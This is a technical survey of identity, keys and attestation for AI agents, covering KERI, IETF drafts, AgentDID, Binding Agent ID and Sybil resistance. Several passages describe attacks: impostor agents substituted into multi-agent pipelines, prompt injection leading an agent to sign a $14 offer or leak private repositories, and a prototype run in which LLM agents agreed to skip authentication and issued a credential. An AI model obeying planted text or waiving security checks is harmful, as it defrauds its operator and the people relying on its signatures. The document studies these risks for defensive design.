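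On a blockchain, no company decides the order of transactions, but the contract's code determines who owns each entry. The ERC-8004 contracts launched in January 2026 were upgradeable, so holders of an administrative key could replace the code while keeping the contract's address and data. This lets them fix a serious bug, but it would also let them, or someone who stole their key, assign entry 4127 to a different owner. The ledger would show the change, but the buyer's agent would accept the new owner as valid.

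Most agents don't keep their own copy of the blockchain, so they ask a company that runs an Ethereum node. That company can give a false answer or none. An agent can guard against this by checking the ledger's cryptographic proofs or asking several companies, much as a KERI validator can use several watchers.

A did:key identifier needs no authority at any layer, but only because it doesn't support key changes, readable names or revocation. KERI comes closest to providing key changes without an administrator, but it can't establish which company an agent belongs to unless an organisation such as GLEIF vouches for the link.

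### What the IETF has settled

The IETF has mostly chosen to adapt existing systems. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the standards companies already use to identify programs and grant them permissions, and defines no new protocol. Its six authors work for companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. In June they presented the draft to WIMSE, the IETF working group on identifying programs across different systems, where running programs are called workloads. They argued that "Agents /are/ workloads", so engineers don't have to start from scratch (IETF, 2026, meeting minutes).

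WIMSE has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September a working group document had replaced it. The group will develop the text, which may change a lot before it becomes a standard, if it ever does. It is still further along than the proposals by Duda and colleagues and by Ihsanullah, which have no working group supporting them.

In October the IETF approved a separate group on finding agents. Its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers how a client learns an agent's address, protocol and services, and names the domain name system as a likely basis. It excludes managing agents' identities and judging whether to trust them. Charles Eckel, an IETF area director, had welcomed these exclusions in August because they left identity to other efforts, such as WIMSE's. The group will therefore help a buyer's agent find A, but won't establish which key belongs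 to A.

The proposals still overlap considerably. The June minutes of the group responsible for OAuth, a widely used system for granting permissions to software, list seven drafts on delegation alone. The IETF (2026) minutes also record that several people had used the acronym AIP for different agent identity proposals, and include the question of whether WIMSE's identifiers could replace them all.

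The IETF's November meeting in San Francisco doesn't seem to have settled on a common identifier for agents. Flanagan describes discussions there about agent identification, delegation and privacy, but reports no decision on one. One session dealt with tracing what agents do on others' behalf. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had requested such a session in May, and the IETF declined in July, so holding one was some progress. Votes at these meetings rarely settle much anyway. For example, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describes the shows of hands at a July session on agent communication as non-binding until the mailing list confirms them.

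The OAuth minutes also distinguish an identifier for one instance of a program from one for its class. A company directory can issue a credential to each running process. An ERC-8004 number, a DNSid name or an A2A card usually describes a service, which its operator may run as one copy or thousands.

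## Does one key pick out one running agent?

Many multi-agent systems don't use keys between their own agents. An orchestrator sends a task to a fixed place in the workflow, such as "reviewer", and treats whatever comes back as the reviewer's work. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies what can happen when something else responds in the reviewer's place.

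The researchers began with 147 recorded runs in which agents answered research questions or fixed software bugs while not under attack. In 45 runs, an agent repeated a failed tool call without checking that the second attempt reached the same endpoint as the first. The missing check is not evidence that anyone had swapped the endpoint. A wider pattern, which the researchers call silent agent substitution, appeared in 77 runs. It was more common in the bug-fixing runs, which used only one agent, so much of it must involve tools rather than one agent standing in for another.

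To test real substitution, the researchers built a pipeline of ten agents and replaced some of them with impostors. Later agents accepted and passed on the impostors' output in 76% to 78% of runs with each of the three language models tested. Reviewing agents filtered out some of the damage, but the pipeline recovered a correct result at most 22% of the time.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 1,080 attack runs, but the experiment it describes would have 720, and it ranks prompt injection as the most effective attack even though its success rates are the lowest. The small difference between models is still believable, because even a very capable model can't tell from a correctly formatted message which process sent it.

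The general weakness is that an agent's name is its place in the workflow, and nothing ties a particular process to that place. Bappy and colleagues recommend a cryptographic check at each handover, which would keep out an impostor without the right key. But how much a signature adds depends on how the operator hands out keys. If the platform gives the key to whatever process it starts in that place, a valid signature still identifies only the place.

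### One key each, or one key for all

One key per instance is the best case for an investigator. A's operator starts three instances, and each generates its own key pair and keeps the private key inside its own process. If one of them quotes a false price, the signature on the offer identifies that instance and rules out the other two.

The buyer's agent can't check that the operator works this way, because three public keys look the same whether three instances generated one each or one instance generated them all. The arrangement also complicates restarts. An instance that keeps its private key only in memory loses it when the process stops, and if it saves the key to disk, someone can copy the file.

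At the other extreme, fifty copies sign with one key. The signature on a false offer shows only that one of the fifty sent it. Including each copy's number in the signed text doesn't help much, since copy 17 can write "32" and the signature will still verify. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, describes the same problem in OAuth, where an agent platform registers a single client identifier and runs all its customers' agents under it. A service that receives only this identifier can't block one misbehaving agent without blocking the whole platform.

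### A snapshot copied with its key

Cloud providers let customers save a snapshot of a running machine, including everything in its memory. Suppose A has just written event 3 in its key event log when somebody takes a snapshot and starts it on a second machine. Both copies have A's signing key and a record of yesterday's discount, and nothing in either copy's memory shows which is the original.

KERI may or may not expose the copying, depending on what the two copies do next:

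| What the copies do | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Visible in the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the log independently | Event 4, linked to event 3 | A different event 4, linked to event 3 | Yes, if someone compares the two |
| Take turns writing to the log | Event 4, linked to event 3 | Event 5, linked to event 4 | No |
| Sign only ordinary messages | Offer to the school | Offer to the hospital | No |

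The first row is a case of duplicity. The slower copy also finds out that something is wrong, because honest witnesses refuse its event.

The last row is the most likely case, because agents sign far more offers than key events. An ordinary signed message has no position in the log, and KERI's rules don't order it relative to other messages. Suppose copy 1 offers the school 200 chairs and copy 2 offers the hospital 200 chairs. A single instance could have produced the same two messages. If the school and the hospital compare their offers and discover that A has only 200 chairs, they learn that A overpromised, but not that two copies of A are running.

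A's operator could number every message and include the hash of the previous one. Two different messages with the same number would reveal the copying to anyone who had both. Numbering would force all of A's conversations into one queue, and each customer could see from the numbers how busy A is. Sealing each offer in the log would have a similar effect, but A would have to wait for receipts from its witnesses each time.

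Pre-rotation lets the operator choose between the copies. If the reserve key was offline when someone took the snapshot, neither copy has it. The operator can rotate A's keys and give the new signing key to one copy. Anyone who has the updated log will then reject whatever the other copy signs as A afterward. Rotation doesn't help with offers already sent, since either copy could have signed them.

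### Sub-agents

Giving each sub-agent its own delegated identifier narrows down which one signed, because the pricing agent and the delivery agent use different keys. But A approved an identifier and a key, not a particular process, so the operator can still run twenty copies of the pricing agent. The problems of shared keys and copied snapshots then recur among those copies.

McGuinness's profile for OAuth handles delegation by listing the chain of agents in the access token. When an agent creates a sub-agent that needs its own token, the sub-agent has to present evidence of its own identity, and the parent's entry stays in the token. A compromised agent therefore can't conceal its involvement by creating sub-agents, because its entry appears in the tokens of all its descendants. If a sub-agent runs on another company's platform, the profile adds no rules, and the result depends on what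 the two companies have agreed.

### A different model behind the same key

A's operator can replace the language model behind A with a cheaper one, or add a line to the prompt telling A never to mention discounts, without changing A's key. Every signature still verifies, so a buyer that spent a week testing how A negotiates cannot tell from the signatures that its results are out of date.

McGuinness's profile includes an optional field for the main model that an agent uses. If the platform changes that model, it must get fresh evidence before the agent can obtain another token, but the server that issues tokens can't detect a platform that ignores this rule. The field can be misleading even when the platform complies. An access token in McGuinness's example lasts half an hour, so it can still list the old model for up to half an hour after a change. An agent may also send individual requests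 to other models without the field changing. The profile defines no field for the prompt.

### When is it still the same agent?

Whether A is "the same" after a change depends on what the question is for. Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent (its prompt, tools and credentials), the running process, and the authority that a principal has delegated to it. The changes discussed so far affect them differently:

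| Change to A | Model | Configuration | Running process | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied snapshot | Same | Same | Two instead of one | Same, but two copies can use it |
| Restart | Same | Same | New | Same until it expires |
| Model update | New | Otherwise the same | Possibly the same | Same |
| New prompt | Same | New | Possibly the same | Same |

Either copy will do for the discount, and so will a restarted A that still has yesterday's records. A buyer relying on its own tests of A's behaviour should care about the model and the prompt, not about restarts.

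An investigator has a harder job, because context passes from one instance to its copies. If A read a malicious web page before someone took the snapshot, both copies have the page in their context. Shutting down the one that first quoted a false price then leaves the other running. If A read the page after the snapshot, only one copy has it. To know which instances to stop, the investigator needs separate keys for them and a record of when they split.

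### Software and instances at the IETF

IETF engineers have been discussing a similar distinction for more than a year. In July 2025, a participant in a working group meeting asked for a distinction between identity as a logical concept and the identity of a specific instance (*WIMSE Working Group Meeting*, 2025). The group's drafts don't make that distinction easy to draw. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2025) defines a workload as a running instance of software. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2025) defines an identifier that is unique to one workload within a trust domain, roughly the set of systems that one organisation manages.

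Together, these definitions seem to give every running copy its own identifier. However, the IETF minutes from that November record a disagreement. One participant wanted credentials to distinguish between instances. Another said that several instances of a workload were still workloads. A third asked how far the group should go, giving the example of a service that wants to ban one instance.

The OAuth group has had the same trouble. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, and a complaint that people were using different words, such as "agent" and "instance", for the same thing.

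OAuth has at least two proposed answers to this question. *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) lets an instance present a signed statement tied to its key. In McGuinness's reading of that draft, only the key then identifies the instance.

McGuinness rejects using a key as an agent's identity and writes that "keys are binding material, not identity". If the key were the identity, every routine key change would look like a new agent, as it does with did:key. In McGuinness's profile, an "attester" gives each instance an identifier that must not come from a key and that stays the same when keys change.

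The objection is weaker against KERI, whose log connects the old key to the new one. The attester also has the weakness, which KERI doesn't, that somebody has to keep the list. The attester is typically the agent platform's own control system. If it gives one identifier to a pool of instances, or reuses an old identifier for a new instance, the servers relying on it can't detect the mistake. McGuinness advises platforms to use only attesters whose practices they have audited.

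The profile also leaves open what an instance is, defining it as a specific "agent session, task execution, or runtime". These can begin and end at different times. A session that moves to a new machine after a crash could keep its identifier if an instance is a session, but lose it if an instance is a runtime.

These proposals are some way from becoming standards. McGuinness's profile is an individual draft, and it builds on a specification, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), that McGuinness has already replaced.

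### Hardware attestation

A buyer that doesn't want to rely on the operator's records needs evidence from the running system itself. An attestation is a signed report, usually from hardware, about what code is running and which key it holds. It generally works like this:

1. A processor loads A's program into a protected area of memory, which other software on the machine can't read, and hashes the program.
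2. The program generates a key pair there and gives the processor the public key, along with a nonce from the buyer's agent.
3. The processor signs a report containing the program's hash, the public key and the nonce. It signs with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The buyer's agent checks the manufacturer's certificate, the nonce and the signature, and compares the hash with that of a program it trusts.

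If the program never reveals its private key, the buyer's agent now knows that a specific program on a genuine processor holds A's key. The host can't copy the key in a snapshot, because the protected memory can't be read from outside. Otsuka and colleagues think that enforcing the uniqueness of an instance requires some tie to hardware like this.

The buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever says which program hash is the right one. Many agents send their prompts to a model on another company's servers, which a report from A's processor doesn't cover. If A's program reads its prompt from a file after starting, the hash won't include the prompt unless the program adds it.

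To keep the same key across restarts, the program has to save it in encrypted form, and an operator may then be able to start two copies from one saved file. Preventing this requires something the operator can't return to an earlier state, such as a hardware counter that goes up with every start.

McGuinness's profile can carry a hardware report in a standard format called an Entity Attestation Token. The server that issues access tokens checks the report but doesn't forward it to other services, which receive at most a rough rating. The profile distinguishes this level of assurance from a platform's statement about its own agents and from a statement by an independent party. For agents on people's own laptops, it warns that the platform normally vouches only for the user's account and the key, not the laptop. The profile is a specification and includes no experiment or cost figures.

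### AgentDID

In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to check an agent's current state without special hardware. Each agent has a DID on Ethereum and two key pairs, one for administering the DID and one for everyday signatures. Trusted issuers examine the agent and sign credentials about its origin, abilities and compliance with regulations.

An issuer checks which model an agent uses by sending it a fresh question and looking for a watermark in the answer, a hidden pattern that the model's operator puts in its text and that anyone can detect. Finding the watermark shows that the answer came from that model, but the agent could have forwarded the question to it and used a cheaper model for everything else.

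When two agents meet, the one doing the checking first sends a nonce and verifies the other's signature and credentials. It then runs two further tests:

- In the readiness probe, the other agent gets a small job and a deadline. In the paper's example, it has to summarise a text, look up the date with one tool and hash the text with another.
- In the context check, both agents hash their record of the conversation so far. The other agent signs its hash, and the two hashes should match.

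Xu and colleagues designed the context check to catch an agent that has lost its memory of a conversation, for example after a reset, not to detect copies. Immediately after a snapshot, both copies of A have the same record and would pass. Later, a copy that missed some messages would fail, but only until the other copy shared the transcript. The readiness probe shows that a working agent is available to whoever holds the key, but the key holder could pass the job to another agent.

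The researchers ran the experiment on an Ethereum test network with agents based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Registration took an average of 15.37 seconds over 100 registrations, and they estimate that each would cost $0.88 at main-network prices. A full check took about 13.5 seconds. Authentication took 6.5 seconds of this, mostly waiting for the blockchain, and the readiness probe took about as long because it had to wait for a language model. The context check took less than a second.

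The total time stayed at about thirteen seconds from one pair of agents to fifty pairs at once. This is encouraging, but fifty pairs is far fewer than the millions of agents the design is meant to serve. A thirteen-second delay is fine before an order for 200 chairs but much too long before every small request between agents that work together all day. The experiment measured speed and cost and didn't include an attacker.

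The paper's security proof assumes that whoever sets up an agent's identity does so correctly and that issuers are honest. Each agent also needs its own list of issuers to trust. An operator that gave one everyday key to fifty copies of an agent could pass all the checks if the copies shared their transcripts.

### Binding Agent ID

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, go further by making the program part of the identity. They point out that someone who steals an agent's key can run any code they like and sign the results. Their identifier combines a hash of the agent's program, a hash of its configuration, its owner's identifier and a readable name. It resembles a self-certifying identifier, but it depends on the agent's code rather than a public key.

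An agent then has to prove that it is running that code. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The agent's program runs inside a virtual machine that produces a proof that the program with this hash turned certain inputs into a certain output. Anyone can check the proof without running the program again.

The agent first proves that a scan of the user's face matches the owner's stored one, then that its own configuration matches the hash on a blockchain. After that, it makes a proof for each turn of its conversation. Each proof includes a check of the one before, so the last proof alone covers the whole history in order.

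Lin and colleagues measured a conversation of three turns on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory:

| Step | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

Generating the five proofs took 2 minutes and 42 seconds in total, while running the program took less than 20 milliseconds per step. Checking a proof takes little compute, so the burden falls on the agent that makes the proofs. According to the paper's appendix, proof size is constant at 150 to 250 KB, but the measured proofs grow by about 250 KB per step. At that rate, the final proof for a conversation of 100 turns would be about 25 MB.

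Registration also costs more than in AgentDID. Lin and colleagues report that registering a user takes 390,325 gas, Ethereum's unit for computing fees, and registering an agent takes 507,763. At the prices Xu and colleagues used, that is about $5.95 and $7.73.

The proofs don't cover the language model's computation. When A asks a remote model what to do, the proof is meant to show that the reply came from a particular server, such as OpenAI's. It doesn't show which model wrote the reply, so the company running the server can change the model without affecting A's identifier.

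The reply may not even have come from the server. The agent records its encrypted connection to the server and proves that the record is valid. But both ends of the connection hold the secret keys that authenticate the messages, so whoever controls A's computer could write a false reply and give it a valid authentication code. Other systems prevent this by involving a third party in the connection, but Lin and colleagues don't describe doing so.

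The face check has a similar gap. The proof compares two lists of 128 numbers, one from the camera and one from the agent's configuration file. Someone who controls the computer could submit the stored list as the new scan and get a perfect match. Both gaps matter because Lin and colleagues explicitly want to protect against attackers who control the computer. Users also have to trust the approved institutions that verify owners' identities.

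When the proofs work, they are good evidence that whoever is using A's key is not a thief running different code, but they can't distinguish A from a second copy of the same code. If A's operator runs fifty copies with one configuration and one name, all fifty have the same identifier and can prove it. A bug fix changes the program's hash, which gives A a new identifier even if the same session continues.

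The chain of proofs doesn't rule out copying either. Two copies can each add their own turn 4 to the proof for turn 3. Both chains are complete and in order, and a buyer who sees only one can't tell that the other exists. Preventing this would require both copies to update a single record of A's latest turn, kept somewhere A's operator can't duplicate it.

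## Who controls the key an agent signs with?

Machines from several companies may contribute to a single signed offer. Suppose A's operator rents a cloud server to run A's program. The program sends prompts to a language model on another company's computers, keeps A's memory in a database hosted by a third, and calls a signing tool when an offer is ready. The model sets the price, but it only produces text and never handles the private key.

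KERI defines the controller as whoever holds the private keys. For A, that means anyone who can get at the key on the rented server, namely the operator and possibly the cloud company. The glossary in Trust over IP's specification instead refers to the entity "in control of" the keys. When a person keeps a key on a phone, the two definitions usually identify the same party. For A, they can identify different parties, because one party can hold the key while others influence what A signs. If the model company updates the model, or a stranger plants text on a web page that A reads, A's next offer may change, and the signing tool will still sign it.

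Even designs that aim to give agents their own identities can leave someone else in control. In AgentDID, a separate controller generates each agent's keys, although Xu and colleagues call the identities self-managed. A controller that kept a copy of those keys could sign as the agent at any time.

### Where to keep the key

| Where the key is | Who can sign without the agent | What a hijacked agent can get signed |
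|---|---|---|
| Host process | Anyone who can read the server's files or memory | Anything |
| Signing service | The service's operator, or anyone with the agent's login | Whatever the service allows |
| Secure hardware | Anyone whose requests the hardware accepts, often including the server's administrator | Anything, unless other software checks the requests |
| Principal's own device | The principal | Only what the principal approves |

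A key kept in the host process is convenient but easy to copy. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for programmers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware used AI tools on those machines to search for the credentials. A thief who has copied a key can sign without the agent or its server until the owner replaces the key, for example by custodial rotation.

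*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends that an agent never hold a long-lived private key in its own memory or files. A signing service can hold the key instead. Some services hand over the key whenever the agent's server needs it, which puts it back in the server's memory, so it is safer for the service to do the signing. Several services can also each hold part of a key and jointly produce an ordinary signature without assembling the whole key, so none of them can sign alone.

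A signing service can also refuse requests. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, has a signing module that won't sign a bare hash, since a hash doesn't reveal what the agent is agreeing to. The module sends any request it can't interpret to a person. These protections fail if the agent's program can call the signing functions directly.

Secure hardware prevents anyone from copying the key, but it doesn't verify who wrote the requests it accepts. Ganesan proposes a separate program, the authenticator, that passes on requests only from processes it started itself. A machine's administrator could defeat this check. Putting the agent's program in the protected area with the key, as in the attestation schemes described earlier, makes this harder, though the host can still influence what the program reads.

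If only the principal holds the key, the agent can't sign anything alone. But a seller's agent that sends 200 offers a day would need 200 approvals, and a person asked that often would probably stop reading the requests. Ganesan suggests a compromise based on passkeys, the key pairs that many people use to log in to websites with a fingerprint or face scan. The principal uses a passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, what it may do there and when its authority ends. The agent's hardware key then signs routine requests, while each risky request needs a fresh approval that covers only that exact action.

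In version 1.0 of the A2A protocol, an agent can seek such approval by pausing a task and sending a request for permission up the chain of delegation until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the protocol, by design, does not specify what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

### The Berlin prototype

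Even if a language model has no access to the key, it may still decide when the key is used. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, tested at Technische Universität Berlin, in which the model ran the whole security procedure.

The prototype had two security domains, representing two organisations, with two agents in each. The agents in one domain were built with LangChain and those in the other with AutoGen. Each agent had a DID, and its public key was on a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia. The private keys and credentials were in ordinary files on the computer that ran the tests, so by KERI's definition, anyone who could read those files controlled the agents' identifiers. The researchers stored them this way for simplicity, since they were not testing key storage.

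The procedure went like this:

1. An orchestrator deployed each new agent with a basic credential, which showed only that it was an agent in that domain.
2. The new agent and the domain's issuing agent authenticated each other. Each proved that it controlled its DID and presented its credentials.
3. The issuing agent gave the new agent a richer credential, which could describe its role or permissions.
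4. Agents from the two domains used their richer credentials to authenticate each other over A2A. Each had to trust the other domain's issuer already.

Ordinary software tools created and checked the signatures. The language model did everything else, following steps described in its prompt. It read each message, decided which tool to call, and passed credentials between the tools and the other agent. The researchers wanted the model in charge because it can interpret credentials written in plain language and adapt the procedure to the situation.

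They report testing five OpenAI models but name four: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Completion rates varied widely between models and procedures. The results for GPT-4.1 show how much depended on the setup:

| Procedure | Runs per model | Completion with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and new credential, LangChain | 100 | Low |
| Authentication and new credential, AutoGen | 100 | Nearly all runs |
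| Authentication between domains, A2A | 10 | Nearly all runs |

The first two procedures had almost the same instructions, so the gap between them can't be due to the model alone. The two toolkits gave the model access to its tools in different ways, which was one cause. The third result is encouraging, but ten runs are too few to show that a procedure is reliable, because one that fails a fifth of the time would still have about an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten.

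Some agents lost track of data they had already received and requested it again. Others waited indefinitely after authenticating, or disagreed with the other agent about which step they had reached. Models also left out or misspelled fields when copying credentials. A few failures had nothing to do with the models, such as when the software couldn't find a file describing a credential's format.

Most of these failures were safe. If a model misspelled part of a credential, the signature no longer matched and the checking tool rejected it. The exception was a run in which one agent failed to authenticate itself, both agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough, and the issuing agent gave out the credential. Cryptography couldn't prevent this because the agents skipped the check.

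This happened once in at least 840 runs, with nobody attacking the system. An attacker could try thousands of times and give the issuing agent a plausible reason to skip the check.

Running the procedure through the model was also slow. Looking up DIDs and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time, and waiting for the models took nearly all the rest. Each credential passed through a model several times, which added to the cost.

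Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that their results depend heavily on their particular implementation. They plan to have ordinary code route the credentials, while the model decides when to start a conversation and whether to share a credential, and interprets what credentials claim. This division seems right because ordinary code can be written to issue a credential only after both checks have passed, however persuasive the other agent is.

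Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. Xu and colleagues cite it but did not test how reliably a model follows the steps. Today's models are much more capable, so they would probably complete far more runs, but they might still agree to waive a check. Later work has moved more of the procedure into the protocol. For example, DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* describes an A2A extension that lets an agent request credentials during a task.

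### Valid signatures from hijacked agents

Suppose A's pricing agent is allowed to sell chairs for $140 or more each. It reads a web page containing planted instructions, follows them, and offers the buyer's agent 200 chairs at $14 each. This attack is called prompt injection. Nobody has stolen the key, and the signature is valid. The signature shows that the offer was signed with the pricing agent's key, but not that A's operator intended to sell at that price.

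Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, measured how often planted text could make an agent sign the wrong document. The agent could use the key but not read it, as with a key in secure hardware. Without further checks, the attack succeeded in 22.2% of 72 trials. It never succeeded when the operator had recorded the correct document's hash before the agent started reading, because the system then signed only documents with that hash.

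The 22.2% figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. The three models in the main results tended to follow planted instructions. The researchers also prompted them to follow all instructions, and left out a fourth model because attacks on it succeeded in only 1 of 48 trials. The hash check result is more useful because the check works the same way no matter how readily a model follows planted instructions.

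But an operator can record a hash only for a document that already exists, so this doesn't work for a pricing agent that writes new offers all day. In such cases, Sambrook and Sovio have the system ask a person. They also tried having a second language model judge whether each request matched the user's wishes, but found that attackers could fool it.

Other defences discussed so far don't solve this problem. Otsuka and colleagues point out that protected hardware runs a hijacked agent just as it runs any other, because the program hasn't changed. Rotating the agent's keys doesn't help either if the planted text is still in its context, because the agent will sign the next false offer with the new key.

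Limits on what the agent may do are more useful. If a separate program enforces the $140 minimum, it will block the $14 offer whatever the agent has read. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which text planted in a public code repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones. The agent's access token covered every repository its user could reach, and a token for one repository would have limited the damage. AGNTCY argues for tying permissions to the task instead of the agent. But a hijacked agent can still do harm within its limits, for example by selling the last 200 chairs to the attacker at $140.

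### The operator or the instance?

Since a signature doesn't reveal intent, there is a case for attaching identity to the principal or operator and treating the agent as a tool. An agent has no legal standing, and its authority comes from a person or organisation. It can't pay compensation and may no longer exist when goods it sold fail to arrive. The operator chose the model, gave it access to the key and set its limits, so it is usually in the best position to prevent mistakes. For a buyer who wants a refund, knowing which company to ask matters much more than knowing which copy of the agent wrote the offer.

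This is a strong argument about who should answer for an agent, but agents still need to be told apart. Arbel and colleagues note that even linking an action to a human principal requires distinguishing between agents, because otherwise one agent's action could be blamed on another's principal. They add that a principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and may have taken reasonable care. They compare holding only principals liable to a law under which Walmart could be punished for a murder an employee committed, but the employee could not. That argument supports holding agents themselves accountable, which requires "thick" identification and not just separate keys.

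The case for instance keys is more practical. They narrow an investigation and let the operator revoke one copy's key without stopping the others. If fifty copies of the pricing agent each send 40 offers a day and one starts quoting false prices, investigators can start with that copy's 40 daily offers instead of all 2,000. Ganesan's design goes further by giving each agent a different key for each service, so a key for one service is useless at another.

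These benefits depend on where the keys are stored. If all fifty are in one file, anyone who can read the file can sign as any copy. An operator that runs its own signing service can do the same. The buyer can't tell from the signatures who has access to the keys, so it shouldn't put much weight on an operator's claim that a single rogue copy was to blame.

An identity system can link an agent's identity to that of a person or another agent. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, an agent's identity includes both the human accountable for it and technical fingerprints of its model and behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues describe access tokens that name the user and the agent in separate fields. KERI's delegated identifiers connect a sub-agent to its parent.

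### What to put in a signed record

A signature on the words "200 chairs at $14" doesn't reveal whether the agent had permission to make the offer, or what it was responding to. A more useful record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Pricing agent's identifier and current key | Which key signed |
| Delegation | Hash of the operator's mandate: chairs at $140 or more, until Friday | What the agent was allowed to do |
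| Request | Hash of the buyer's enquiry | What the agent was answering |
| Inputs | Hashes of the web pages and messages it read | What might have misled it |
| Action | Offer of 200 chairs at $14 to this buyer | What it did, and for whom |
| Order and time | Message 318, the buyer's nonce, 10:42 UTC | When it acted |
| Approval | None | Whether a person agreed to this action |

Investigators can see the problem at once by comparing the mandate with the action, because $14 is below the minimum. They can find the cause only if the operator kept the web pages themselves. The hashes let them check whether anyone has altered the saved copies. They could then run the agent with and without the suspicious page, though a language model may give different answers to the same input.

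The time in a record is only the signer's claim, but outside evidence can narrow down when the agent signed. The buyer's nonce shows that the agent signed after the buyer sent it, and a dated receipt from an independent service shows that the record existed by the receipt's date.

Ganesan's proposed format has many of these fields. Each signed request includes the service's address and nonce, the mandate's hash, the action, a counter, whether a person approved the action, and how well the hardware protects the key. The format has no field for the agent's inputs, which would be useful to have after a hijacking. If the counter doesn't increase, the service treats the key as copied and revokes it. This check wouldn't detect two copies of an agent that share an authenticator, because the counter would keep rising.

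It also matters who writes the record, since a hijacked agent could misreport what it read. In Ganesan's design, the authenticator signs the records with its own key and includes requests it refused. Each record contains the hash of the one before. The authenticator sends the latest hash to a service with each request, so the operator can't quietly delete a record later. An administrator could switch the authenticator off, but this would leave a detectable gap. Actions that need no key, such as editing a local file, are recorded only if the agent's own software reports them. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, so nobody knows how much it would slow agents down or how carefully people would read its approval prompts.

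In *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), both agents sign a record of each interaction, and a blockchain stores a hash that commits to many such records. A seller therefore can't change the price in its own copy without the buyer noticing.

Delegation is the hardest field to fill in when a task passes through several agents. KERI's log shows that A approved the pricing agent's identifier, but not that A gave it this task. Ganesan requires each agent's mandate to stay within the limits of the mandate above it. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions, so software may be unable to determine whether "quote prices" is narrower than "manage sales". They found no protocol in use that can prove which person authorised an action three or four steps down the chain. Many companies would struggle to gather the messages involved. In the Gravitee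 survey they cite, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into how their agents communicate with each other.

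## What does a Sybil attack do to identifiers that cost nothing to make?

A self-certifying identifier prevents other people from signing as A, but A's operator can still make a thousand more identifiers and sign as each of them. KERI doesn't prevent this. Watchers can catch an operator who shows two histories for one identifier, because the logs conflict. But if the same operator runs A, B and C as three sellers, each has its own consistent log, so there is no conflict to find. The buyer's agent with three offers for 200 office chairs still can't tell whether they came from three firms or one.

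### The price of a million identifiers

Most of the work in making an identifier is generating its keys. lib25519 (2026), a software library for a common type of signing key called Ed25519, lists a speed of 28,641 clock cycles per key pair on one core of an AMD Zen 4 processor. At the test machine's 4.301 billion cycles a second, a key pair takes 6.7 microseconds and a million take 6.7 seconds. A benchmark of another library, *ed25519-keygen/graviola*, gives a similar rate of about 159,000 key pairs a second.

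A KERI identifier with pre-rotation needs two key pairs and a signature on the inception event. Signing takes 31,993 cycles on the same core, so the total is

2 × 28,641 + 31,993 = 89,275 cycles, or about 21 microseconds.

The hashes add a little more time, so a million KERI identifiers take one core somewhat over 20 seconds to make. If a rented core costs five cents an hour, that comes to a small fraction of a cent. The operator can supply any witness receipts from its own machines.

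Some identifiers do cost money to create. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of 381,489 gas for creating one type of programmable account on Ethereum. At the prices Xu and colleagues used for AgentDID, that is about $5.80, or $5.8 million for a million accounts. But an ordinary Ethereum account is only a key pair and a hash, and it costs nothing until someone uses it.

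### Douceur's four lemmas

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority, strangers on a large network can't show that they are different parties. In his model, the parties know each other only through messages broadcast to everyone. Honest parties follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty parties can do anything their resources allow, including presenting several identities. Everyone can use public-key cryptography, and nobody can break it. Douceur suggests a hash of a public key as a natural form of identity, so the model covers self-certifying identifiers.

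Conditions in the model are better for honest parties than those on a real network, because messages always arrive within a fixed time and nobody can overload the network. An attack that works in the model should therefore also work on a real network.

Without an authority, a party can test identities itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for others. A useful test demands more from the identities combined than one party could do alone. For example, the buyer's agent could send each seller a different random number y and ask for values x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined in that order ends in a certain number of zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the average work of finding an answer, while checking an answer takes a single hash.

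Douceur proves four lemmas about such schemes. In the table, ρ is the attacker's resources divided by those of the weakest party that must be able to pass. C is the number of honest parties, F is the number of faulty ones, and q is the number of vouchers an identity needs. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

| Lemma | How an identity gains acceptance | Identities that faulty parties can present |
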